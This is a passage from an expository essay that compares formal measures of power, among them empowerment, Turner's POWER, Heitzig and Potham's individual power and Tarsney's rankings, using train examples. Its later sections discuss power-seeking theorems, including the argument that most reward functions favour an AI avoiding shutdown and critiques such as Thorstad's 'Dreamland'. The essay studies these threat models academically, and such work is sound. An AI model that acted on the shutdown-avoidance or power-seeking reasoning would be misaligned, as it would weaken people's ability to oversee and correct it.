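The agent maximizes empowerment on menu B by picking each action a quarter of the time. It then fails half the time and reaches each target one time in eight, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty about the result. Once the action is known, the target and failure are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. In general, an agent with n targets and reliability p has an empowerment of p × log₂ n bits. An agent that has 1,024 targets but misses nine times in ten therefore also has 1 bit, the same as menu A.

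The tie makes sense for a communication line because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, capacity describes what happens over many uses. Someone who signals repeatedly with menu B gets 2 bits across half the time, an average of 1 bit per attempt. But that average doesn't apply to a traveller who makes the journey only once. Klyubin and colleagues meant their measure to capture how far an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world, and here the reliability comes from repetition.

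Empowerment also depends on whether one action's failure looks like another action's success. The two trains that each went to the wrong town one time in ten gave 0.531 bits. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person attains whichever of two goals they pursue 90 percent of the time, and every miss leads to the same failure, which is distinct from both goals. Empowerment there is 0.9 bits. The actions are just as reliable in both cases, but in the second a failure can't be mistaken for the other action's success. Because empowerment measures only how well outcomes distinguish actions, it would not change if the outcomes were rearranged so that they no longer matched the agent's intentions.

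POWER has no special penalty for risk. For any one reward function, a half-chance of reaching a target is worth half the target's reward plus half the failure outcome's reward. The best of four uniform rewards averages 0.8 and the failure outcome averages 0.5, so menu B scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Menu A scores higher because each extra target adds less than the one before. Going from two sure targets to four would add only 0.133, slightly less than the 0.15 that menu B loses by failing half the time.

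This result depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose that menu A's two outcomes are among menu B's five targets, and that one of the five, chosen uniformly at random, has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. Menu A then has a POWER of 0.4 and menu B 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable utility generalizes reachability in this way, with one reward function for each state. So Turner and colleagues' formula can assign more POWER to either menu, even if the modeller treats all outcomes alike.

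The reachability score adds half-chances together, so the four targets on menu B contribute 2, the same as menu A. The failure outcome contributes another 0.5, so menu B scores higher only because the agent can fail.

Individual power with ζ = 2 squares each capability before adding, so a capability of 1/2 counts as 1/4. The five squared capabilities add up to 1.25, which gives a power of log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits.

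The last row of the table is a reason for caution about menu A's lead. Once the agent can choose the failure outcome for certain, menu B matches menu A on both POWER and individual power. This extra action should not matter if nobody would ever want the failure outcome, so much of the comparison depends on whether that outcome should be included among the goals.

### What ζ controls

The exponent ζ determines how much an uncertain goal counts relative to a sure one. A goal with capability c counts as c^ζ of a sure goal. A goal with a one-in-two chance therefore counts as 1/2 of a sure goal at ζ = 1, 1/4 at ζ = 2 and 1/8 at ζ = 3. For a one-in-ten chance, the values are 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Raising ζ shifts the measure from favouring many moderate capabilities to favouring a few near-certain ones.

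At ζ = 1, a transfer of capability between goals doesn't change power, because the sum of capabilities stays the same. Reliability preference, together with the other axioms, therefore requires ζ > 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow ζ = 1, since their results on the link with empowerment don't need reliability preference.

The axiom alone does not determine whether menu A or menu B scores higher, because menu B's capabilities add up to 2.5 and menu A's to 2, so no series of transfers turns one into the other. Menu B scores higher when 5 × (1/2)^ζ is greater than 2, or when ζ is below about 1.32. If failure is not a goal, the totals are equal and menu A scores higher for every ζ above 1.

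Even at ζ = 2, enough unreliable options outweigh a few reliable ones. Seven options that each succeed half the time and share a failure outcome tie with two sure outcomes, and eight such options beat them. The agent with 1,024 targets and a one-in-ten chance of hitting any of them has 3.47 bits of individual power, against 1 bit for menu A. This agent fares much worse under POWER. With uniform rewards it scores 0.55, and adding more one-in-ten targets would not raise its score above that. Individual power therefore gives more weight to certainty than POWER does in the comparison between A and B, but much less when the options are very unreliable and very numerous.

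### The arguments for ζ = 2

Heitzig and Potham give two main arguments for choosing 2. One concerns the range of the scale. Suppose the goals divide the possible outcomes into k groups, so that every outcome attains exactly one goal, and consider three cases:

- The person can bring about any of the k goals for certain. Individual power is log₂ k.
- The same outcome happens whatever the person does. Individual power is 0.
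- Each goal comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does. Individual power is (1 − ζ) × log₂ k.

They suggest that the person is all-powerful in the first case, nobody has any power in the second, and "nature" is all-powerful in the third. By symmetry, nature's total control should score as far below zero as the person's scores above it. This requires 1 − ζ = −1, so ζ = 2. With four goals, the three scores are then 2, 0 and −2 bits.

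The argument depends on leaving the present state out of the goal family. If the present state is included, as Heitzig and Potham require, individual power is never negative and the range is not symmetric for any ζ. The argument also requires accepting that a person with no influence over a random outcome has less power than a person with no influence over a fixed one, even though neither can change the outcome. Ranking them this way may still be useful for discouraging an AI system from creating uncertainty.

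The other argument goes back to empowerment. For one-step choices, with each outcome as a goal and a person who picks the best action for each, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as

max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − ζ × H(S′ | A) ]

At ζ = 1 the formula is ordinary empowerment. Higher values increase the penalty for uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Menu A scores 1 bit for any ζ and menu B scores 2 − ζ, so they tie at ζ = 1 and A scores higher for any ζ above 1. At ζ = 2 the formula becomes mutual information minus remaining uncertainty, and Heitzig and Potham count this simplicity in favour of ζ = 2. Simplicity is a weak reason to choose that value, because ζ determines how much a person's chances of reaching an outcome count, and ζ = 1 gives an even simpler formula.

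They add that setting ζ = 2 makes individual power closely related to collision entropy, a measure of uncertainty based on the chance that two independent draws give the same result. If a person has no influence and each outcome is a goal, individual power equals minus the collision entropy. This connection to known mathematics doesn't show that people's power works this way.

### Whether certainty deserves a premium

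In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham originally set ζ above 1 to give an AI system an incentive to reduce uncertainty. They interpret this choice as risk aversion or a preference for reliability, and compare it to theories of choice in which people give a probability p the weight p^ζ. But risk aversion is an attitude that not everyone has, and it is not obvious that a measure of power should include it.

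Suppose one person can have either of two jobs just by asking. Another can apply for any one of four jobs, including those two, and has an even chance of getting it. Neither knows yet which of the four they will want, and all four are equally likely. Each person then has a 50 percent chance of ending up with the job they want. The first is certain to get it if it is one of their two and has no chance otherwise, while the second has an even chance whichever job it is. One could reasonably call the second person more powerful, because they have a chance at all four jobs. Inclusion does not rank the two people, because each has a lottery that the other lacks.

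People need reliable steps to carry out long plans, but this doesn't justify the premium because capability already takes it into account. A plan with ten steps that each work 90 percent of the time succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and that is its capability before discounting. Squaring it gives 12 percent, which counts the same risk twice.

The premium could also lead an AI system to narrow a person's choices. If someone has an even chance at each of two goals, the system can raise their individual power by making one goal certain and the other impossible, for any ζ above 1. At ζ = 2, raising a capability from 0.9 to 1 adds 19 times as much to the sum as raising one from 0 to 0.1. The system would therefore often increase the person's power more by perfecting something they can nearly do than by giving them a new option.

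Menu B looks worse than many real situations because it allows only one attempt. Suppose instead that a failure returns the traveller to the platform to try again, with a discount factor of 0.9. The capability C for each target satisfies C = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5C), so C is about 0.82, compared with 0.9 for a sure target. Counting only the targets as goals, and keeping ζ = 2, menu B has 1.42 bits of individual power and menu A has 0.70.

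## Independence from what the agent wants

Turner and colleagues' formula can put menu A above menu B or below it, depending on how the modeller spreads the rewards. One way to avoid such choices would be a measure of power that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. Several authors ask for this, but the request can mean three different things:

- Actual-goal independence: the score stays the same when the agent's own goal changes.
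- Neutrality: the measure treats all candidate goals alike, so swapping the agent's capabilities for two goals leaves the score unchanged.
- Goal-freeness: the formula contains no goals at all.

Actual-goal independence is the easiest to defend. If power were measured by how much utility an agent can attain under its own goal, a traveller who wants to go to town A would have more power at a station with one train to A than at a station with trains to B, C and D. At the second station, the traveller could become powerful just by deciding to like B. Heitzig and Potham also have a practical reason for the requirement. They want an AI system to protect people's power without guessing their goals, which change and are hard to infer.

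| Measure | Actual-goal independence | Neutrality | Goal-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility for the agent's own goal | no | no | no |
| POWER | yes, if the distribution ignores the agent's goal | only if the distribution is symmetric | no |
| Reachability score | yes | yes | no, since every state acts as a goal |
| Individual power | yes | yes, among the listed goals | no |
| Empowerment | yes | yes | yes |

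A distribution over goals is symmetric if swapping the labels of outcomes leaves it unchanged. The neutrality axiom for individual power lets the score depend only on how many goals have each level of capability. Other people's goals still matter, because a person's capability depends on what others do. Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all their possible goals, so a traveller's power can depend on which goals the modeller attributes to the train driver.

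### Averaging needs a distribution

Suppose one menu is {a, b}, another is {c, d, e}, and every option is a sure outcome. If all five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the larger menu has the higher POWER, at 3/4 compared with 2/3. If the rewards for c, d and e are instead uniform between 0 and 0.5, the larger menu's POWER halves to 3/8, and the smaller menu has the higher POWER. The same is true whenever the upper limit on those three rewards is below 8/9.

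The ranking can flip even if each reward is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If c, d and e always have the same reward, the agent gains nothing by choosing among them, and the larger menu scores only 1/2. Empowerment and the reachability score still rank the larger menu higher in all these cases.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. Their example has a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and another state where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state. With independent uniform rewards, the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 and the other state 2/3. But if the only possible reward function gives 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere, the terminal state has a POWER of 1 and the other state 0, because the agent can't reach the terminal state from there.

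Turner, posting as TurnTrout, discussed this objection on the forum LessWrong with another user, habryka, who pointed out that averaging over utility functions requires first choosing how much weight each one gets. If someone samples only from strange functions that favour being unable to do things, the agent will just want to shut itself off. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states one can take the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, or at least assume that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. This gives neutrality without much information about which goals are reasonable. He added that the theorems cover only finite models and that it is unclear what the maximum-entropy distribution over infinitely many utility functions would be.

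The reply works for sure outcomes. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, a longer menu of sure outcomes never scores lower than a shorter one. Once chance comes in, it is not enough. With independent uniform rewards, the two sure outcomes of menu A beat the four half-chances of menu B. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Menu B then wins, by 0.222 to 0.190. Both distributions are neutral, so neutrality can't choose between them. Maximum entropy does choose the uniform one, but only after someone has decided that rewards can take any value from 0 to 1. It also gives no reason to think that people's goals look like that, and someone who cares about a few outcomes and is indifferent to the rest is closer to the second distribution. (Some rankings do hold for most distributions, and Turner and colleagues build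 their theorems on these.)

Economists ran into the same difficulty with a formula much like POWER. According to Foster, Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to list the preferences a person might turn out to have, give each one a utility function and a probability, and take the probability-weighted average, across these preferences, of the utility of the best option on the menu. Arrow wanted a complete ranking because he thought freedom would otherwise have no operational meaning.

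One of Foster's examples shows what this costs. A film fan called Kamala is sometimes in the mood for dance scenes and sometimes for fights. Her utilities for three films are:

| Film | Dance mood | Fight mood |
|---|---|---|
| w | 5 | −5 |
| y | 0 | 0 |
| z | −3 | 3 |

The menu {w, y} gives her 5 in a dance mood and 0 in a fight mood, while {y, z} gives her 0 and 3. Arrow's measure therefore ranks {w, y} higher if the probability of a dance mood is above 3/8. The ranking depends on the utility scales as well as the probabilities. Doubling all the fight-mood utilities doesn't change her preferences between films in either mood, but it raises the threshold to 6/11, so at even odds {y, z} now ranks higher.

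One menu ranks at least as high as another under every possible set of probabilities only if it does at least as well in every mood, as {w, z} does against {y}. Foster calls this the effective freedom ranking. It requires neither probabilities nor utility scales, but it is only a partial ordering, so it does not rank {w, y} against {y, z}.

### Good options and dreadful ones

Amartya Sen's objection to counting options is also an objection to neutrality. In an example that Foster adapts from Sen, one menu has three options called "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has three called "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Everyone prefers any option on the first menu to any on the second. The menus still offer equal freedom under the counting rule, and under any measure that treats outcomes alike, since swapping labels turns one menu into the other. Empowerment is 1.585 bits for both because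 its formula doesn't take into account how good or bad the outcomes are.

Sen made the same point with single options. Barberà and colleagues quote a case in which Sen wants to walk home and compares being able only to walk with being able only to hop on one leg. He found it absurd to call these situations equally free. Adding a dreadful option to a good menu, such as Sen's example of being beheaded at dawn, raises the same problem. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, quote a later paper in which Pattanaik and Xu accept that such an option would not normally make anyone freer.

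Sen wanted the agent's own preferences to decide what counts, which gives up actual-goal independence. Potoms and Lauwers do the same with a rule that compares the agent's favourite option on each menu and breaks ties by counting the favourites on each. Jones and Sugden had suggested using the preferences that a reasonable person could have in the agent's position. As Barberà and colleagues note, these need not include the agent's actual preferences. Their approach keeps actual-goal independence and gives up only neutrality, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Jones and Sugden take the list as given.

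Pattanaik and Xu built their later answer on this idea. They count only the options that at least one reasonable preference ranks best on the menu. This rule excludes beheading, and hopping adds nothing for someone who can walk. But it doesn't settle Sen's first example. If reasonable people disagree about which of the three dreadful options is least bad, so that each is best for somebody, all three count and the menus still tie at three options each.

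The rule also breaks weak option monotonicity. Suppose a traveller can take any of three buses, each of which some reasonable person would like best. The railway then adds a train that every reasonable person prefers to all three. No reasonable person would now rank a bus first, so the count falls from three to one, although the traveller can still take any of the buses. Barberà and colleagues report an argument by Sugden that could defend this result, which is that an obviously superior option may leave a person with less to think about. That matters to someone who values freedom because it exercises the mind, but a measure of power should record what the traveller can bring about.

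Barberà and colleagues describe a second version of the rule. When it compares two menus, it leaves out any option that every reasonable person would consider worse than something on the other menu. All three good options now count and none of the dreadful ones do, and adding the train no longer lowers the ranking. However, this version can rank menus in a cycle, and it fails on the same example of buses, ferries and a train as Puppe and Xu's rule.

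POWER can accommodate Sen's objection through its distribution over rewards. If a menu of three good options has independent rewards uniform between 0.9 and 1, and a menu of three dreadful ones has independent rewards uniform between 0 and 0.1, the good menu scores 0.975 and the dreadful one 0.075. A single good option scores 0.95, and a single dreadful one 0.05. Having three options instead of one therefore adds 0.025 to either menu, and the gap of 0.9 between the menus comes from how pleasant the outcomes are.

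Neutrality and Sen's objection contradict each other, so no formula can satisfy both. If power means control over what happens, the two menus should score the same, and neutrality is the better requirement. This fits Oberman's condition that a measure should not give agents a higher score for being lucky enough to have good outcomes within reach. Sen's examples are still a good reason not to use such a measure to judge how well off people are.

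### Choosing the goal family

Individual power can be calculated without a probability distribution, but the modeller must still use judgement to choose the list of goals. Every state must belong to at least one goal, a rule that hardly restricts the list and that Heitzig and Potham call a very weak form of goal-agnosticism. For example, a list whose only goal is "anything at all" satisfies the rule and gives everyone 0 bits of power.

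Heitzig and Potham worry that a modeller could get the list of goals wrong, or that someone could manipulate it, because some goals are much broader than others and some come in many more variants. Suppose one person can be sure of seeing either a doctor or a lawyer, and another can be sure of getting red, white or rosé wine. If we ignore discounting and the present state, a list with all five goals gives the first person 1 bit of power and the second 1.585 bits. A list with only one entry for wine gives the second person 0 bits, although neither person's situation has changed. A wine company could therefore make its product look empowering by listing every vintage as a separate goal.

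They hope to draw the list from large language models' general knowledge of human goals, so that nobody needs data about a particular person's goals. This would help with actual-goal independence, but the model could still divide some kinds of goal more finely than others, perhaps because people write more about those kinds.

The weights could also be explicit. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an expected value, using probabilities that the AI system updates as it learns about the person. The faster the system learns, the more it acts like an ordinary assistant rather than a system that simply empowers people. The measure loses neutrality as soon as the probabilities differ. If the system becomes certain of one goal, the measure reduces to the person's capability for that goal and loses actual-goal independence as well.

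Their other proposal is a "canonical" goal family, in which each single state is a goal and there are no others. The modeller then has no separate list to choose, although the score depends even more on how the model divides the world into states. The proposal is simplest if the possible futures form a tree, so that only one path leads to each state. It also assumes that a person pursuing a distant state does so one step at a time, aiming at the next state on the path. Let p(s′) be the probability of getting from s to s′ when the person aims for s′. Individual power then follows from a recursive formula:

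2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum over next states s′ of p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

Here I(s) is individual power in bits, so 2^I(s) is the sum inside the logarithm. The 1 is for the present state, which the person has already attained. Every goal beyond s′ requires getting to s′ first, which multiplies its capability by γ × p(s′). All the goals on that branch share this factor, so it factors out of the sum, and the score already computed for s′ can be reused without going through the goals one by one.

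With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a final state has a sum of 1, or 0 bits. A station with two sure trains to final towns has a sum of 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 2.62, or 1.39 bits. If each of those towns instead has two sure trains to final towns, the sum at the first station is 1 + 0.81 × (2.62 + 2.62) = 5.24, or 2.39 bits.

With this family, a traveller on a train that makes ten more stops scores 2.25 bits, even though they can't get off or change direction. The traveller who can choose between two towns scores only 1.39 bits. The first score is higher because each stop is a state and therefore a goal, and the traveller on the train is sure to attain all of them. The family also leaves out goals such as "be in A or B", so, like the reachability score, it doesn't register the safe-compromise train. A family containing every possible set of states would register that train and treat the states just as evenly.

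If several paths can lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula but treat each goal as a path instead of a state. Suppose a traveller can go north or south from a station, and both routes end in the same town. The formula gives 1.98 bits because it counts the town once for each route. Counting each state only once would give 1.71 bits. A destination with many routes therefore gets many entries among the goals, which is the kind of distortion the canonical family was supposed to remove.

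## Power rankings that hold for most goals

POWER depends on a distribution of rewards that is hard to justify. One response is to stop measuring power with a single number and rank one situation above another only if the ranking holds for nearly any choice of goals. All other pairs stay unranked.

### Relabelling the rewards

Turner and colleagues build a ranking of this kind by permuting rewards among states. A permutation moves each state's reward to another state or leaves it in place. Applying a permutation to a distribution over reward functions gives a new distribution with the same rewards on different states. The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions that permutations can produce from it.

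Suppose station X has sure trains to towns A and B, and station Y has one sure train, to town C. Town C always has a reward of 1, while A and B have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. If we leave out the stations themselves, the orbit has three members, because the certain reward could sit in any of the three towns:

| Town with the certain reward | POWER at X | POWER at Y |
|---|---|---|
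| C | 0.667 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |

Y has more POWER under the original distribution, but X has more under the other two. Turner and colleagues say that one state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give it strictly more POWER as give it strictly less. For example, if two towns have a reward of 1 and the third has 0, X scores 1 under all three arrangements and Y scores 1 under only two, so X has more POWER under one arrangement and ties with Y under the others.

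In the earlier comparison of the menus {a, b} and {c, d, e}, the smaller menu had more POWER when its rewards ranged up to 1 and those of the larger menu only up to 0.5. That distribution has ten members in its orbit, one for each pair of outcomes that could have the wider range. The larger menu has more POWER under the other nine.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state's options contain a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions. Each option here lists the discounted time the agent would expect to spend in each state under some policy. The relabelling must swap labels in pairs, so that doing it twice restores the original labels. In the example, swapping A and C turns Y's only train into one of X's.

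The proof pairs the members of the orbit. Suppose Y has more POWER than X under some distribution, and swap the rewards of A and C.

- X now has a train to the reward that used to be in C, so its new score is at least Y's old score.
- Y's train now leads to the reward that used to be in A, which X could already reach, so Y's new score is at most X's old score.

Y's old score was higher than X's, so X's new score is higher than Y's. Every distribution that favours Y therefore has a partner that favours X, and no two distributions share a partner, so the distributions favouring Y never outnumber those favouring X. If X also has an option left over that would be the single best one under some reward function, then more distributions favour X than Y in at least one orbit.

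If rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A ranking that holds for most of the orbit must then hold for that member, so the state with the copy has at least as much POWER under every such distribution.

The result treats all members of an orbit equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice. It also compares only two states at a time. Most distributions may rank one state above a second, and most may rank the second above a third, without a majority agreeing on the whole order. Finally, the theorem requires an exact copy. If X's trains broke down one time in a hundred, it would no longer apply, because no relabelling can turn a train that arrives 99 percent of the time into one that always arrives.

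### Four relations between sets of lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* develops a similar idea for decision trees. A decision tree is a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes (at least three in this paper). Each strategy gives a lottery over the outcomes, and an agent's power depends on the set of lotteries available to it. The agent maximizes expected utility and must choose which of two trees to enter.

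Tarsney tests each ranking on a "random agent", whose utility function comes from an unknown distribution. The distribution must be symmetric, must give every region of possible utility functions a positive probability, and must give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. A ranking can then be a guide to the agent's choices in three grades:

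- Weak convergence: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree as the lower-ranked one.
- Strict convergence: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked tree.
- Absolute convergence: it chooses the higher-ranked tree with probability 1.

Each grade has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney compares four rankings. The first is the inclusion ordering described earlier.

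| Relation | A tree ranks above another if its lotteries include | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | all of the other's, and more | strict |
| Interiority | all of the other's, with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of the other's, with room to spare in every direction | strict |

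Inclusion reaches the strict grade because the extra lotteries are better for some agents and worse for none. It doesn't reach the absolute grade because many agents have no use for the extra lotteries and choose at random.

Three trains can illustrate interiority. Each reaches its own town with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The railway then changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1. A traveller can now take any mixture of towns that was available before and move a little probability from a town they like less to one they like more. Everyone who isn't indifferent between all three towns therefore prefers the new service.

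Permuted inclusion looks like a modest extension of inclusion, but it loses the strict grade. Tarsney's counterexample, recast as trains, has one station with a single train and another with two:

| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First station, only train | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second station, train 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second station, train 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping A and B turns the first station's train into train 1, so the second station ranks strictly higher. But every train has the same chance of C, so only the choice between A and B matters. Travellers who prefer A go to the first station, those who prefer B go to the second, and a random traveller is equally likely to prefer either. Train 2 is useful only to travellers who would have chosen the second station without it.

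Permuted interiority avoids this because the space around the copy contains better lotteries whatever an agent prefers. A random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Some agents who narrowly prefer the original will switch once the copy has better lotteries around it, but others won't. For example, someone who cares only about A will still choose a station whose train goes mostly to A over a higher-ranked station whose trains go mostly to C.

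### Why no complete ranking can work

All four relations leave some pairs unranked. This is unavoidable, because Tarsney proves that no complete ranking meets even the weak grade. Two trees with the same three outcomes are enough to show this.

In tree 1, the agent rules out one outcome, and chance picks between the other two with even odds. In tree 2, the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5, and each of the others has probability 1/5. The best expected utility in each tree depends on how many outcomes the agent likes:

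| Utilities of the three outcomes | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent with utilities (0, 1, 1) avoids the bad outcome in tree 1 but can't get that outcome's probability below 1/5 in tree 2. An agent with utilities (1, 0, 0) wants to make the first outcome as likely as possible, and it can make it more likely in tree 2 than in tree 1.

One distribution gives 99 percent of its probability to (0, 1, 1) and its rearrangements, in equal shares, and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over all utility functions. It meets all three conditions, and under it a random agent chooses tree 1 at least 99 percent of the time. A second distribution does the same for (1, 0, 0) and its rearrangements, and under it a random agent chooses tree 2 at least 99 percent of the time.

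A complete ranking has to put one tree at least as high as the other. Weak convergence fails for the second distribution if tree 1 is put at least as high, and for the first distribution if tree 2 is. The same proof works for any larger number of outcomes n, with probability 1/(n − 1) for each remaining outcome in tree 1 and 3/(n + 2) for the favoured outcome in tree 2.

Turner and colleagues' count can't rank the two trees either. Every member of the orbit of (0, 1, 1) favours tree 1, and every member of the orbit of (1, 0, 0) favours tree 2, so neither tree has at least as much POWER for most distributions.

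Tarsney describes the difference as one between easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best 1 and the middle one u, tree 1 is worth (1 + u)/2 and tree 2 is worth (3 + u)/5, so tree 1 is better when u is above 1/3. An agent's choice therefore depends on whether it sees the middle outcome as nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst, which symmetry doesn't determine.

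Formulas that return a number must compare any two situations, even when the ranking depends on the goal. The table includes one that Tarsney considers, which takes the highest probability the agent can give each event (a set of outcomes) and averages these over all events. Individual power here counts each single outcome as a goal and leaves out the starting state.

| Measure | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
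|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits | 0.214 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Average over all events | 0.688 | 0.650 |
| Reachability score | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | −0.42 bits | 0.11 bits |

Empowerment has no goals in its formula, but it still ranks the trees as an easy-to-please agent would. The reachability score and individual power rank them as a hard-to-please agent would, because they count only single outcomes as goals. If every non-empty set of outcomes counted as a goal, individual power would also rank tree 1 higher.

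With uniform rewards, an agent chooses tree 1 two-thirds of the time. Uniform POWER correctly predicts the choice for that population because it assumes uniform rewards. A measure not fitted to a particular kind of agent must either leave some pairs unranked or sometimes predict the less likely choice.

### The triviality objection

These rankings link power to usefulness so closely that they may be uninformative. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then more of it is always useful. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if you give up nothing to get them, but nobody concludes from this that intelligent machines will seek them.

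Gallow also separates the value of having power from the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether pursuing power makes sense depends on what the agent would have to give up, and how much that matters depends on what the agent wants.

Gallow's definition is relative to an agent's own ends, whereas Tarsney's relations can compare sets of lotteries when the ends are unknown. Tarsney accepts that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary but gives two reasons to think the results matter.

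First, if one position beats another by interiority, every agent with a preference will accept some small risk to get it. In the example of the improved trains, any traveller who isn't indifferent would accept a 10 percent risk of ending up in their least favourite town for the better service. Even someone who likes two towns equally, and so gains least, gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 0.8. This definitely predicts how agents will behave when the risk is small, but not when it is larger.

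Second, the relations cover several goals that people have thought useful for almost any purpose. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival ranks at least as high by inclusion. An agent can ignore free information, so getting free information never removes a lottery. Money and energy can extend an agent's reach in every direction, though Tarsney notes that this takes more idealization.

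Turner and colleagues deny that seeking POWER is always optimal by definition, and they give a counterexample. An agent whose rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, with a discount factor close to 1, chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3, and it prefers the second two times in three. The same numbers apply to a traveller who can go straight to a station with trains to towns A and B, or go first to town C, where they can stay for good or continue to the station. Town C has more POWER because it keeps all three towns available. But the traveller likes A or B best two times in three, and then stopping in C only delays them.

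Gallow argues that real agents can care about how an outcome comes about, as when a machine would rather not interrupt its calculations. If each outcome records the choices that led to it, two different routes never lead to the same outcome. Inclusion and interiority then can't rank the routes, which leaves only the permuted relations.

In that setting, Gallow does find that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later, but this isn't the same as favouring power or safety. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If it picks a complete plan in advance, it will probably play, because only one of its many plans takes the safe option at once. None of Tarsney's relations ranks playing above the safe option. The safe option has a certain outcome, while every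 plan that begins by playing carries a one-in-six chance of immediate death.

### What a majority of goals can predict

The theorems get much of their attention because of a larger argument that advanced AI systems would try to take power from people. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers of such systems. Designers choose and test rewards with some care, so counting all possible rearrangements of rewards doesn't show what they are likely to build. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

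Thorstad (2026) illustrates the point with a human example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone meets an old lady and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best choice. Yet the person was never likely to hold most of these rearranged values, and adding more crimes to the list would not make a crime more likely.

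This is a good objection to using the count as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using the count to rank power, because being able to do many things doesn't imply being likely to want to do them. Thorstad makes a similar distinction. An agent that seeks POWER puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

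*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* might seem to answer the objection because it drops the assumption of optimal choice.

This 2022 paper covers any decision rule that is "retargetable", meaning that changing a parameter, such as the goal, can change its choice. For example, a rule might pick A if a number from 1 to 6 is set to 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. But this is still a count of settings, and Thorstad asks which settings are likely.

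Thorstad's other main example does affect the ranking. Turner and colleagues argue that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because a machine that is off stays in one state forever. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the machine could do outside, and most reward functions favour going there.

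If the theorem's defenders accept this, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to the value of shutdown too. That reply is the natural one for a measure of power, since a machine in Dreamland can't affect anything outside it. But it requires judging which states really differ, much like judging whether a red car and a blue car are different options.

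Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or that they will be hard to align with human goals. An agent could also be averse enough to seeking power to outweigh power's usefulness, though someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. Tarsney concludes that the idea that power is a generally useful goal is partly true but may predict little, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

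The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximizer, whether easy or hard to please, can do better than absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in probability change expected utility only slightly. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes chooses this over tree 2. An agent chooses tree 1, which can rule out an outcome completely, only if it values the middle outcome at more than 48/49 of the way from the worst to the best. If rewards are uniformly distributed, about 2 percent of agents do.

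One agent can have absolute power without others having less. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power to get an outcome depends on the others being unable to prevent it. In a world with many such agents, nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking more power often requires sacrifices, so the rankings are much less useful for predicting what anyone will do.

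## How the description of states changes the score

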